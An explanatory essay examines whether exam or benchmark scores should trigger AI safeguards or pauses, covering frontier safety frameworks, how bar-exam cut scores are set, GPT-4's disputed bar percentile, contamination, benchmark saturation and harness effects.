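# Should a Benchmark Score Trigger Safeguards or a Pause in AI Development?

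## What is a capability threshold, and what can it trigger?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the largest AI models test a new model before they release it. Some tests measure how useful the model is, and others look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or giving expert advice on weapons. Since 2023, a growing number of these companies have also written down in advance which abilities would require them to protect a model better, hold it back or stop training. People still disagree about what should count as proof that a model has reached such a threshold. One candidate is a test result alone, such as passing a professional exam or getting a top score on a well-known benchmark.

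A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. A capability threshold is a level of ability, stated in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires some response. Developers usually describe this level in words, for example "can help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon". Nobody can observe that ability directly, so someone has to choose a trigger, which is an observable result that they will treat as showing that the model has reached the threshold. The trigger can be a benchmark score or the result of a trial with human volunteers.

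The response may be a safeguard or a pause. A safeguard lowers risk while work continues, such as filters on what users can ask, limits on who gets access, or stronger protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A pause stops training, internal use or release until a stated condition is met. An if-then commitment links the threshold to the response. The developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and promises to delay if they are not. Developers publish their thresholds and responses in a policy called a safety framework.

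### A model that could teach a novice to make a weapon

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through the usual example, biological and chemical weapons, in detail. Few people have the expertise to build such a weapon, but many more could if a model were able to replace a human expert adviser. The threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person through back-and-forth conversation, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

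If a model has that ability, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. Both conditions are needed because users have found jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get models to drop their trained refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training altogether. A developer that cannot meet the conditions should not release the model or even store it. In practice, the developer would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs, before any model has the full ability.

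Ideally, researchers would run an experiment to measure how much a model helps novices make a weapon. They would give determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise basic equipment, public sources and the model, and tell them to make the weapon. A control group would try without the model, and the difference in success between the groups would be the model's uplift. Nobody can run this experiment, because a success would produce a real weapon, so evaluators use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. They can also let novices consult a human expert who plays the part of a future model, then turn the transcripts into test questions. The cheapest method, and the most common when the Carnegie Endowment published its account, is to ask the model written questions about biology and chemistry. This gives a quick, repeatable score,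 but it is the least similar to the ideal experiment.

### From a score to a response

A developer who acts on a benchmark score makes three inferences, any of which can be wrong: that the score reflects an ability, that the ability raises a risk, and that the risk justifies the response.

A benchmark score can overstate or understate a model's ability. A model may score well because it memorised similar questions during training, in which case it will do worse on unfamiliar problems. It may also score badly because the testers were poor at elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's best performance. Another team with better tools could find an ability the first team missed.

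The risk from a model depends on conditions outside the model as well as on its capabilities. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members that year were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It cites Meta's example of an enabling capability, doctoral-level proficiency in biology, and notes that such a capability does not guarantee harm in the planned setting. An attacker may still face other obstacles. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives the example of laboratory skill. If a lack of that skill is what stops novices, a model that answers every written question has not removed the obstacle unless it can also get a novice through the practical work.

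Measuring risk also requires a baseline, and developers have not agreed on one. They can compare a model with the tools that existed at a fixed date, such as 2023. This baseline stays constant, but it restricts a careful developer while rivals release similar models with weaker protection. Alternatively, developers can count only the risk a new model adds to what is already available. Total risk then climbs, because many models may each add an amount too small to matter alone. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

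If a model has a dangerous ability but good safeguards, its developer may not need to do anything more. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes two thresholds in sequence. Developers first ask whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if they released it without additional safeguards. If it does, they ask whether the model with its safeguards is acceptable to release or train further. Testing the model's abilities helps answer the first question but hardly helps with the second.

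Doubts about each link compound. Someone who is 80% sure of each of the three links, and treats them as independent, should be only about 51% sure of the whole chain (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### Tests that rule danger out

A rule-out test avoids part of this problem because it is easy enough that failing it is good evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability. For example, a model that does worse on basic biology questions than a person without AI help is unlikely to help much with developing weapons. Passing the test is not good evidence that a model has the capability, since many harmless models and students can also answer basic biology questions.

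Failing a test can be stronger evidence than passing it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before the test there is a 10% chance that a model has the dangerous ability. Models with the ability pass 99% of the time, and models without it pass 40% of the time. A fail lowers the chance that the model has the ability to about 0.2%, while a pass raises it only to about 22%. If models improve until those without the ability also nearly always pass, a pass leaves the estimate at about 10%.

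Even a failed test is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if certain assumptions hold. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the claim that a system is safe, lists these assumptions under "inability arguments". A red team, a group that plays the attacker, works out how someone could cause a disaster with the model and designs proxy tasks that anyone following those strategies would have to be able to do. The model must fail these tasks even after the developer has trained it specifically to do them, and that training must be good enough to bring out whatever ability the model has. The model must also remain incapable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or its developer modifies it. Finally, the red team must be about as inventive as the real users, because it can't design proxy tasks for strategies it hasn't thought of.

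Developers can also leave a buffer by using a test that is easier than the real task. A model will normally pass such a test some time before it reaches the threshold, so a developer who responds then has time to prepare. But this also means that some responses will come too early, or for models that never become dangerous.

### Responses in order of cost

The least burdensome response to a worrying score is more testing. Automated benchmarks run quickly, while studies with human participants take longer and need expert staff. The Frontier Model Forum describes a rough progression in which developers first compare the new model with older ones on benchmarks, then test it for the particular skills whose lack holds attackers back. If no such obstacle remains, they simulate large parts of an attack with and without the model. A high benchmark score is ample reason to move to the next stage,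 because a false alarm would take up only some staff time and perhaps a few weeks.

Safeguards on release have greater downsides. Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what users ask, or try to remove knowledge of a field from the model. All of these also hinder legitimate users, since a biologist working on a vaccine asks some of the same questions as an attacker. Still, a developer can add these measures as a precaution on fairly weak evidence and loosen them if later tests are reassuring.

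Securing model weights against theft is harder to improvise, and nobody can recover a stolen model. Protection has to be ready when the model is, so the decision depends partly on a forecast of what the next model will be able to do. The relevant capabilities are also those the model has with its refusals removed, because a thief would remove them. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter describes triggering security requirements as a commonly given purpose of dangerous-capability tests. Painter is policy director of METR, a non-profit that develops such tests.

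A developer that restricts release to vetted customers, or keeps a model in-house, gives up revenue and withholds benefits such as help with medical research. To justify this, it needs to know both what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), for example, says that if a developer cannot stop users from getting help with biological weapons from a model, it should not deploy the model, even to its own staff.

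A pause in training is the strongest response a threshold can trigger. In the same proposal, a developer that cannot protect the weights from theft should secure them as well as it can and develop no further models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. For abilities that could cause human extinction, METR thought a developer might have to commit to an indefinite pause. The case for a pause therefore requires evidence that the model has the ability, or soon will, and that no protection now available would contain it. Even a high score on a benchmark of the model's abilities is evidence only for the first of these.

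This order is approximate. A small company might find it cheaper to hold back one release than to build security that can resist a foreign intelligence service. But the general point holds, as the invented numbers above show. A 22% chance that a model could help a novice build a weapon is enough to justify an expensive trial. If a developer halted training at every such result, nearly four in five halts would be false alarms, meaning that the model lacked the dangerous ability. METR listed constant false alarms among the possible downsides of its own proposal. Someone who expects a single miss (a failure to act on a model that does have the ability) to kill a great many people may accept those odds anyway, but someone who doubts that expert advice is what attackers lack will not.

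### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Other dangerous industries mostly use risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Under British nuclear regulation, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The ability to advise a novice on weapons is a capability threshold because it describes what a model can do, but not how often anyone would use it to kill people.

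Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues say, but nobody can yet estimate the risks from AI reliably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that AI has no history of well-understood failures like aviation's. It presents capability thresholds as a workable compromise, more closely tied to harm than a limit on training compute and easier to measure than a probability of disaster. Koessler and colleagues recommend using both kinds. Developers would decide how much risk is tolerable, work out which capabilities would push the risk past that level, and then base day-to-day decisions mainly on those capabilities.

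Companies have largely skipped the first of these steps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it attaches no probability to any particular risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) likewise found that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management. Without a stated risk tolerance, a developer has little basis for justifying a test-score threshold of 80% rather than 60% or 95%.

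### From one proposal to twelve frameworks

METR, then named ARC Evals, described the general scheme in September 2023. It asked developers to state which observations would make it unsafe to continue, what protections they needed, how they would detect early warning signs, whether they were prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check. Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind a week earlier. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes its most notable feature as a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

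Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies there promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lets companies define thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment setting, and adds only that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* (2024).

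Only three of the sixteen companies had released detailed policies before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the versions then in force, all of which the companies reserve the right to revise.

| Element | Frameworks that have it (of 12) | Companies without it |
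|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation during testing | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Nearly all the companies include the less disruptive responses, but a third set no conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI have capability thresholds but no such conditions, while NVIDIA mentions pausing development but has set no capability thresholds. METR also names xAI and the coding-model company Magic as the two that rely most on numerical benchmarks. Both are among the five companies that don't commit to eliciting a model's full capabilities, so a low score from either is weaker evidence that a model is safe.

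## What does passing a professional exam show about a model?

A developer who wants to tie safeguards to a test score has to pick a threshold, and professional exams already have one. Licensing boards for lawyers and doctors have long set passing marks to separate competent beginners from people who should not yet practise. Whether a passing score shows that a model can do what a newly licensed lawyer or doctor can do depends on how boards set the mark and what they can assume about the people who take the exam.

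### How a board sets the mark

An exam's cut score is the mark that separates a pass from a fail. Boards often set it with the Angoff method, which the American testing expert William Angoff described in 1971. According to *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*, examiners use this method for the first step of the US medical licensing exam and for British tests of doctors who trained abroad.

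The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the Uniform Bar Exam that many US states use to license lawyers, went through the process in May 2025 for a new version of the exam. Schwartz (2025), who runs the organisation's testing research, describes a workshop with a panel of 84 lawyers, judges, law teachers and bar officials. They first agreed on a description of the "minimally qualified candidate", someone who only just deserves a licence. This person knows the core legal concepts, can spot the significant issues in a case, can do basic research and writes at a functional level, but may still need guidance on complex analysis and professional judgment. For each multiple-choice question, the panelists then estimated what percentage of such candidates would answer correctly. They discussed their estimates and then made them again.

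The rest is arithmetic, which Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Insights into the Angoff method*, set out. The board adds up each judge's estimates, then averages the totals across judges. Here is an invented example with three judges and five questions:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the buyer accept the offer? | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Did the driver owe a duty of care? | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
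| Can the court hear this second-hand statement? | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Does the neighbour have a right of way? | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Does an old rule on future gifts of land void this will? | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Total | 3.50 | 3.00 | 3.10 |

Each total is the number of questions that the judge expects a borderline candidate to get right. The cut score is the average of the totals, 3.2, so a candidate needs four correct answers to pass. Judge A has a stronger candidate in mind than the other two judges. If A pictured someone weaker and lowered every estimate by 0.15, A's total would fall to 2.75 and the cut score to 2.95, so three correct answers would be enough.

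Real boards use more judges and many more questions, which makes the result steadier. Shulruf and colleagues simulated 4,900 panels and found that, on longer tests, going beyond 15 to 20 judges added little precision. But they could measure precision only because they had built a true cut score into the simulation, and nobody knows the true cut score for a real exam. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls it practically impossible to estimate how likely a minimally acceptable person is to answer each question correctly. It treats choosing a cut score as policy-making rather than a mathematical technique.

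The US bar examiners seem to accept much of this. For the written questions, their panelists set the threshold by picking real answers that they considered only just good enough. The panelists also said what failure rates they would find reasonable, as a check on the other results. The workshop produced a recommended range of passing scores, and each state sets its own.

### What a board can take for granted about people

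The bar exam does not test whether a candidate can calm an angry client, notice that a witness is leaving something out, or keep track of a case for two years. The board can leave these skills out because its candidates are people, nearly all of whom have been through law school and have dealt with other people all their lives. More than 80% of the panelists at the 2025 workshop had current or recent experience of working with newly licensed lawyers. The panelists pictured a whole person who was just fit to practise and estimated how many questions that person would answer correctly.

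Concluding that a model is fit to practise because it passed reverses this reasoning. The reverse inference works fairly well for people, because the years of study and experience that teach them what the exam tests also teach them many of the skills it leaves out. A model learns law differently and may have the knowledge without the skills. It may also have abilities that no borderline candidate has, such as reading a thousand pages in a few minutes.

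The estimates for single questions are also about people. In the example above, all three judges gave their lowest estimates to the question on future gifts of land, because candidates forget the details of the rule. For a model that has read hundreds of explanations of that rule, the question may be as easy as the one about the buyer. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) points out that people take the bar exam closed-book, while a model can in effect take it open-book because it has stored so much of the material in training. He adds that the exam covers general law rather than the law of any particular state, and that lawyers' daily work does not consist of answering multiple-choice questions.

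A model's exam score may not show how well it does a related task, such as grading. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had eight models write essays for the Thai bar exam and then grade essays. A model's rank as a candidate did not predict how closely its grading matched that of a group of other judges. Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest exam score, 8 out of 30, but was the strongest grader on one of the study's measures. Few people would expect that result among human students, but eight models are too few to establish a pattern.

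Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. An exam can have good construct validity for people but poor construct validity for models, because the link between tested and untested skills in people may not hold for models. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that limited construct validity makes benchmark scores too high in some cases and too low in others. Scores are too high when developers can optimise for the test, and too low when a model fails for an incidental reason, such as being unable to operate a web form.

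### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known exam result for a model dates from 14 March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4 and announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Newspapers and legal scholars repeated the figure widely.

The Uniform Bar Exam is scored out of 400 points. Half are for 200 multiple-choice questions and half are for a written section of six essays and two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, for a total of 298. The most common passing score is 270.

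OpenAI did not document how it had turned 298 into a percentile, and the bar examiners publish no percentiles. The only explanation Martínez found was a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who had run the exam for OpenAI. It referred to a percentile chart "generally available online". The most prominent such charts came from Illinois, and the one for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score much lower. The median score was about 264 in February, compared with about 282 in July.

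Martínez then worked out where GPT-4 would stand in other groups. The latest available July chart from Illinois put it at about the 68th percentile. For people taking the exam for the first time, he assumed that scores follow a bell curve, took the average of 287.6 from the bar examiners' data, and derived the spread from the passing score and pass rate in New York. That gave the 62nd percentile. To compare GPT-4 with people who had passed, he removed everyone below 270, who made up about 31% of first-time takers. GPT-4 had beaten 62 in every 100 first-timers, of whom 31 had failed, so it had beaten 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. (His abstract gives about 48%.)

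| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The figures for written work are the least certain, because Martínez also doubted the score of 140. The graders were lawyers without training as bar examiners. They reported no formal scoring guide and compared GPT-4's answers with good sample answers from Maryland that had no published scores. The multiple-choice score is much better supported. When Martínez ran those questions again, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, compared with 75.7% in the original test.

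His experiments with prompts matter more for anyone considering such a score as a trigger. When he just asked GPT-4 to answer each question, it got 70.9% right. When he told it that it was taking the bar exam, gave it worked examples and specified the format of the answer, it got 79.5%. The new prompt moved the same model from the 48th to the 82nd percentile on the multiple-choice half, compared with people who had passed.

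According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject Martínez's conclusion. But the dispute is about GPT-4's rank and hardly affects whether it passed. With 158 points from multiple choice, GPT-4 needed only 112 on the written half to reach 270, and fewer than one in twenty first-time takers score that low. GPT-4 would therefore have met a threshold worded as "passes the bar exam" in 2023 on nearly any reading of the evidence. If the threshold had been "scores in the top 10%", the result would have depended on which online percentile chart was used.

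### Exam results in 2025 and 2026

Newer models do much better than GPT-4 on many exams, though the gains are uneven. Law professors at the University of Maryland give models their own final exams and grade the answers on the same curve as their students'. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 got three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B (TaxProf Blog, 2025). Three semesters earlier, GPT-4-turbo's answers would have earned between a B+ and a D. *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (TaxProf Blog, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, tested a year after o3, got two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+. The professors saw no noticeable improvement over o3, though they warn that their sample is small and may be mostly noise.

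Two of o3's lower grades had causes that would not have affected a human student. Its administrative law grade suffered because its training data ended before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a central case on how far courts defer to government agencies. In another course, the professors failed to give o3 an important part of the instructions.

Leading models now often outscore the best human test-takers on fixed-answer exams. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared models with the top human scores on four Indian law exams, including those for judicial posts in Delhi. Averaged over several years, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human score on all four, by 7.6 to 25.3 marks. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) reported that GPT-5 answered 93.4% of the questions correctly on a US certification exam for privacy professionals, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 91.1%. Both models scored lowest, or nearly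 lowest, on the privacy laws of individual states.

Essays are harder to judge. In the Thai study, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20 out of 30, above the pass mark of 15. The study counts them as the only two of the eight models to pass, a rate of 25% compared with 36% for the 42 students. But it also lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 16, and if that counts as a pass, the models' pass rate was about the same as the students'. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested models on a Polish exam for public-procurement adjudicators, concludes that human examiners are still essential wherever the grade depends on the quality of a legal argument. Using human examiners makes written exams slower and more expensive to use as a trigger, and the result depends partly on who grades them.

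Bean, Payne and colleagues write in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) that models have reached "nearly perfect scores" on medical licensing exams. They wanted to know whether those scores translate into good decisions by patients.

### What happens when people use a model that passes

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten short cases that someone might face at home, such as a young man with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each. The options ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant received a case, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

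The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly relied on internet searches and their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group and gave the same cases directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
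|---|---|---|
| Model alone (average of three) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | odds 1.76 times those of participants with a model | no significant difference from participants with a model |

The control group's odds imply that it named a relevant condition in at most about 48% of cases. People with a model named one less often than people without a model, even though each model alone was right at least 90% of the time.

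In 16 of the 30 conversation transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out details that the model needed. Over the whole study, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, well below their rate when tested alone. They suggested 2.2 conditions on average. About a third of these were correct, and participants were little better than chance at picking out the right ones. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

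The exam scores did not predict any of this. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions that matched their ten cases from a standard set of medical exam questions. The models mostly scored above the human pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the matching questions while the people using it were right less than 20% of the time. Replacing the human participants with a second model that played the patient did not help much either, because its success at naming conditions was unrelated to real people's success.

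Part of the gap came from the models rather than the users. Even when given the full case, the models chose the right course of action only 56% of the time. They were much worse at deciding whether someone should wait for an appointment or call an ambulance than at identifying which diseases fit a set of symptoms, a different skill that is close to what the exam questions test.

The models in the study date from 2024 and lack the extended reasoning of current ones. The participants were healthy volunteers, paid £2.25 each, and had less reason to press the model for a good answer than someone who is ill. People who use a model every day may also learn to ask better questions. Bean and colleagues say newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but they leave open whether real users would benefit. The study is strong evidence that an exam score doesn't measure a model's uplift.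 It is weaker evidence about a model that works on its own, for which the figures for the model alone are more relevant.

### Questions a model may have seen before

A human candidate gains little from memorising last year's exam paper, because the board writes a new one. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include past exam questions and their answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Kapoor and colleagues note that close paraphrases of test questions also leak into training data, where a search for exact copies would miss them.

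One way to check whether a model has memorized an exam's answers is to alter the questions and see whether its score falls. If a model has only learned that the answer to a certain question is C, shuffling the answer choices will reveal this. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* used this check on the Law School Admission Test, the law school entrance exam. It reports the first documented perfect score by a model on an officially published version of the test. Shuffling the answer choices had no meaningful effect across eight models. When the researchers removed the reasoning that models write out before answering, the leading models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points, mainly on the questions that test logic.

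So the models had not simply memorised the letters of the correct answers. But the test had already been published, so a model could have memorised the wording of those answers, which would also let it score well after the shuffle. A more demanding check would change the facts in each question so that a different answer became correct. A model relying on memory would then tend to give the old answer.

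New questions avoid much of the difficulty. The Maryland finals are useful because the professors give models the same newly written exams as their students. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes benchmarks such as LiveBench that draw on recent sources for the same purpose. Even with new questions, a developer can train a model on thousands of similar ones and improve its score more than its usefulness. In a medical example from Kapoor and colleagues, a model that always guesses will do better on multiple-choice questions than one that admits uncertainty, but a doctor relying on the model would prefer that it admit uncertainty.

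### What a pass is evidence of

The best reply to these doubts is that exam scores rose as models became more capable in general. Martínez estimates that GPT-3.5 would have ranked at about the 2nd percentile of first-time bar takers and GPT-4 at the 62nd. The Maryland grades rose in three semesters from between D and B+ to between B and A+. Models also got better at practical work that no licensing exam covers. In 2026 Kapoor and colleagues had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and get it through Apple's review. A person had to intervene once, which was avoidable, after the agent lost track of where it had stored some login details. People who took the 2023 exam results as a sign that models would soon do far more skilled work were closer to the truth than those who dismissed the results as memorisation.

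But the size of the rise depended heavily on the exam. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 80 percentile points higher than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, 40 higher on the law school admission test, and no higher on the writing part of the Graduate Record Examination, which US universities use for postgraduate admissions. A regulator relying on a single exam could therefore have seen a large improvement or none, depending on the exam. Comparisons between top-scoring models are even less informative. The Maryland professors describe GPT-5.5 as a better model than o3, but its grades were no better, and eight exams were too few to reliably show a small difference. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

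Passing a fresh, competently graded exam is good evidence that a model knows the material and can apply it to short, clearly stated problems at least as well as a borderline human candidate. It is also fair evidence that the model could help a professional who knows what to ask and can check the answer. It is weak evidence that a member of the public would make better decisions with the model, or that the model could handle a case or a patient from start to finish. To support those claims, a developer would have to test people using the model, or test the model on the whole job.

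A fail means little if elicitation was poor, since a gap as large as the one between Martínez's two prompts could decide whether a model near the cut score passes. A panel set that score by picturing a new lawyer or doctor who could safely start work under some guidance. The panelists didn't have to consider how much a model with the same knowledge could help millions of people at once, or what harm any of those people might do with that help.

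## What can a benchmark tell us once models have saturated it?

The other fixed result people propose as a trigger is a top score on a well-known benchmark. Most benchmarks have no passing score, because researchers build them to compare models rather than to license them. A saturated benchmark still shows that each of the best models can do nearly all of the benchmark's tasks, but it doesn't show how much harder a task any of them could do.

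### A formula for saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a saturation index that runs from 0 to 1. It compares the gap between the best model and the fifth-best with the gap that luck alone could produce:

```
n_eff = n^α
SE    = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s_k(1 − s_k)] / n_eff )
R     = (s₁ − s_k) / SE
S     = exp(−R²)
```

- s₁ is the best score and s_k the k-th best, both as fractions of the maximum. Normally k is 5.
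- n is the number of questions, and n_eff is the number that the formula gives the benchmark credit for. The exponent α, normally 0.5, shrinks the advantage of very long benchmarks.
- SE is the standard error of the gap, roughly how far it would move by chance if the models answered a different set of similar questions.
- R is the gap measured in standard errors.
- S is the saturation index. It is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise.

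Suppose five hypothetical models score 95%, 94%, 94%, 93% and 92% on a benchmark of 400 questions. The effective number of questions is √400, or 20. The standard error of the gap between the highest and lowest scores is √((0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 20), or about 0.078. The gap is 0.03, or about 0.386 standard errors, so the index is exp(−0.386²), or about 0.86.

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the saturation index for 60 widely used text benchmarks. They found high saturation (an index of 0.7 or more) in 29, including 14 with very high saturation (0.9 or more).

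That count depends on α. If all 400 questions in the example counted in full (α = 1), the index would drop from 0.86 to 0.05. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change to their real data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five, but the order from most to least saturated hardly changed. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure, and the ranking is more reliable.

The index measures how close models are to each other, not how capable or dangerous they are. Nothing in the formula depends on what the questions ask. It doesn't even require high scores, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Three invented sets of scores on the same 400-question benchmark show the effect:

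| Top five scores | Saturation index |
|---|---|
| 95%, 94%, 94%, 93%, 92% | 0.86 |
| 35%, 34%, 34%, 33%, 32% | 0.96 |
| 70%, 35%, 34%, 34%, 33% | 0.002 |

The second group of models fails about two-thirds of the questions but has a higher index than the first. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation rather than saturation, but acknowledge that the two are often hard to tell apart. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the index to different kinds of task and found real examples. Most writing benchmarks had a high index even though their top scores were well below the maximum, while the mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect top scores.

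In the third row, a new model has doubled the best score and the index has fallen almost to zero. A safeguard tied to the index would switch off just as one model pulled far ahead of the rest. The index also doesn't distinguish between five models that all know basic biology and five that could all guide a novice through making a pathogen.

Designers have few proven ways to keep a benchmark useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public benchmarks and those with hidden questions, but only four of the 60 kept their questions hidden. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, though part of that result comes from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Benchmarks written by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as an example, but Anthropic's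 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version in July 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

### From near zero to the ceiling

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a collection of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

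The first score comes from the original 50 problems, and the second from a corrected set of 43 that Epoch AI published in June 2026. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if Tier 4 had the same share of errors and each one made a problem impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored about 58% on the original set. The errors therefore explain little of the rise from 5%.

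AI models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to over 60% in about six months. The benchmark consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5% around the benchmark's release in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

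A developer who chose a score of 50% on ARC-AGI-3 as a trigger in March could reasonably have expected years to prepare, but would have had about six months. The only clear warning would have been the July result, which came less than six weeks before the model that passed 50%.

A benchmark isn't saturated in Akhtar and colleagues' sense just because one model scores near the maximum, since it can still distinguish that model from weaker ones. But it has little room left to measure stronger models. A model ten times as capable as GPT-6 Astra could score at most 2.4 percentage points higher on FrontierMath Tier 4.

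### Two scores on one day

GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day because it was run with two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports both scores. The lower score came from a standard harness that the foundation uses for every company's models, and the higher one from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context during a long game.

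So a trigger of "90% on ARC-AGI-3" would have required a response to GPT-6 Astra under one harness but not the other. The standard harness is better for comparing models, and the foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. The higher score is more relevant for deciding on safeguards, because a determined user can build a better harness too. If a rule specifies a score but no harness, whoever runs the test chooses which harness to use.

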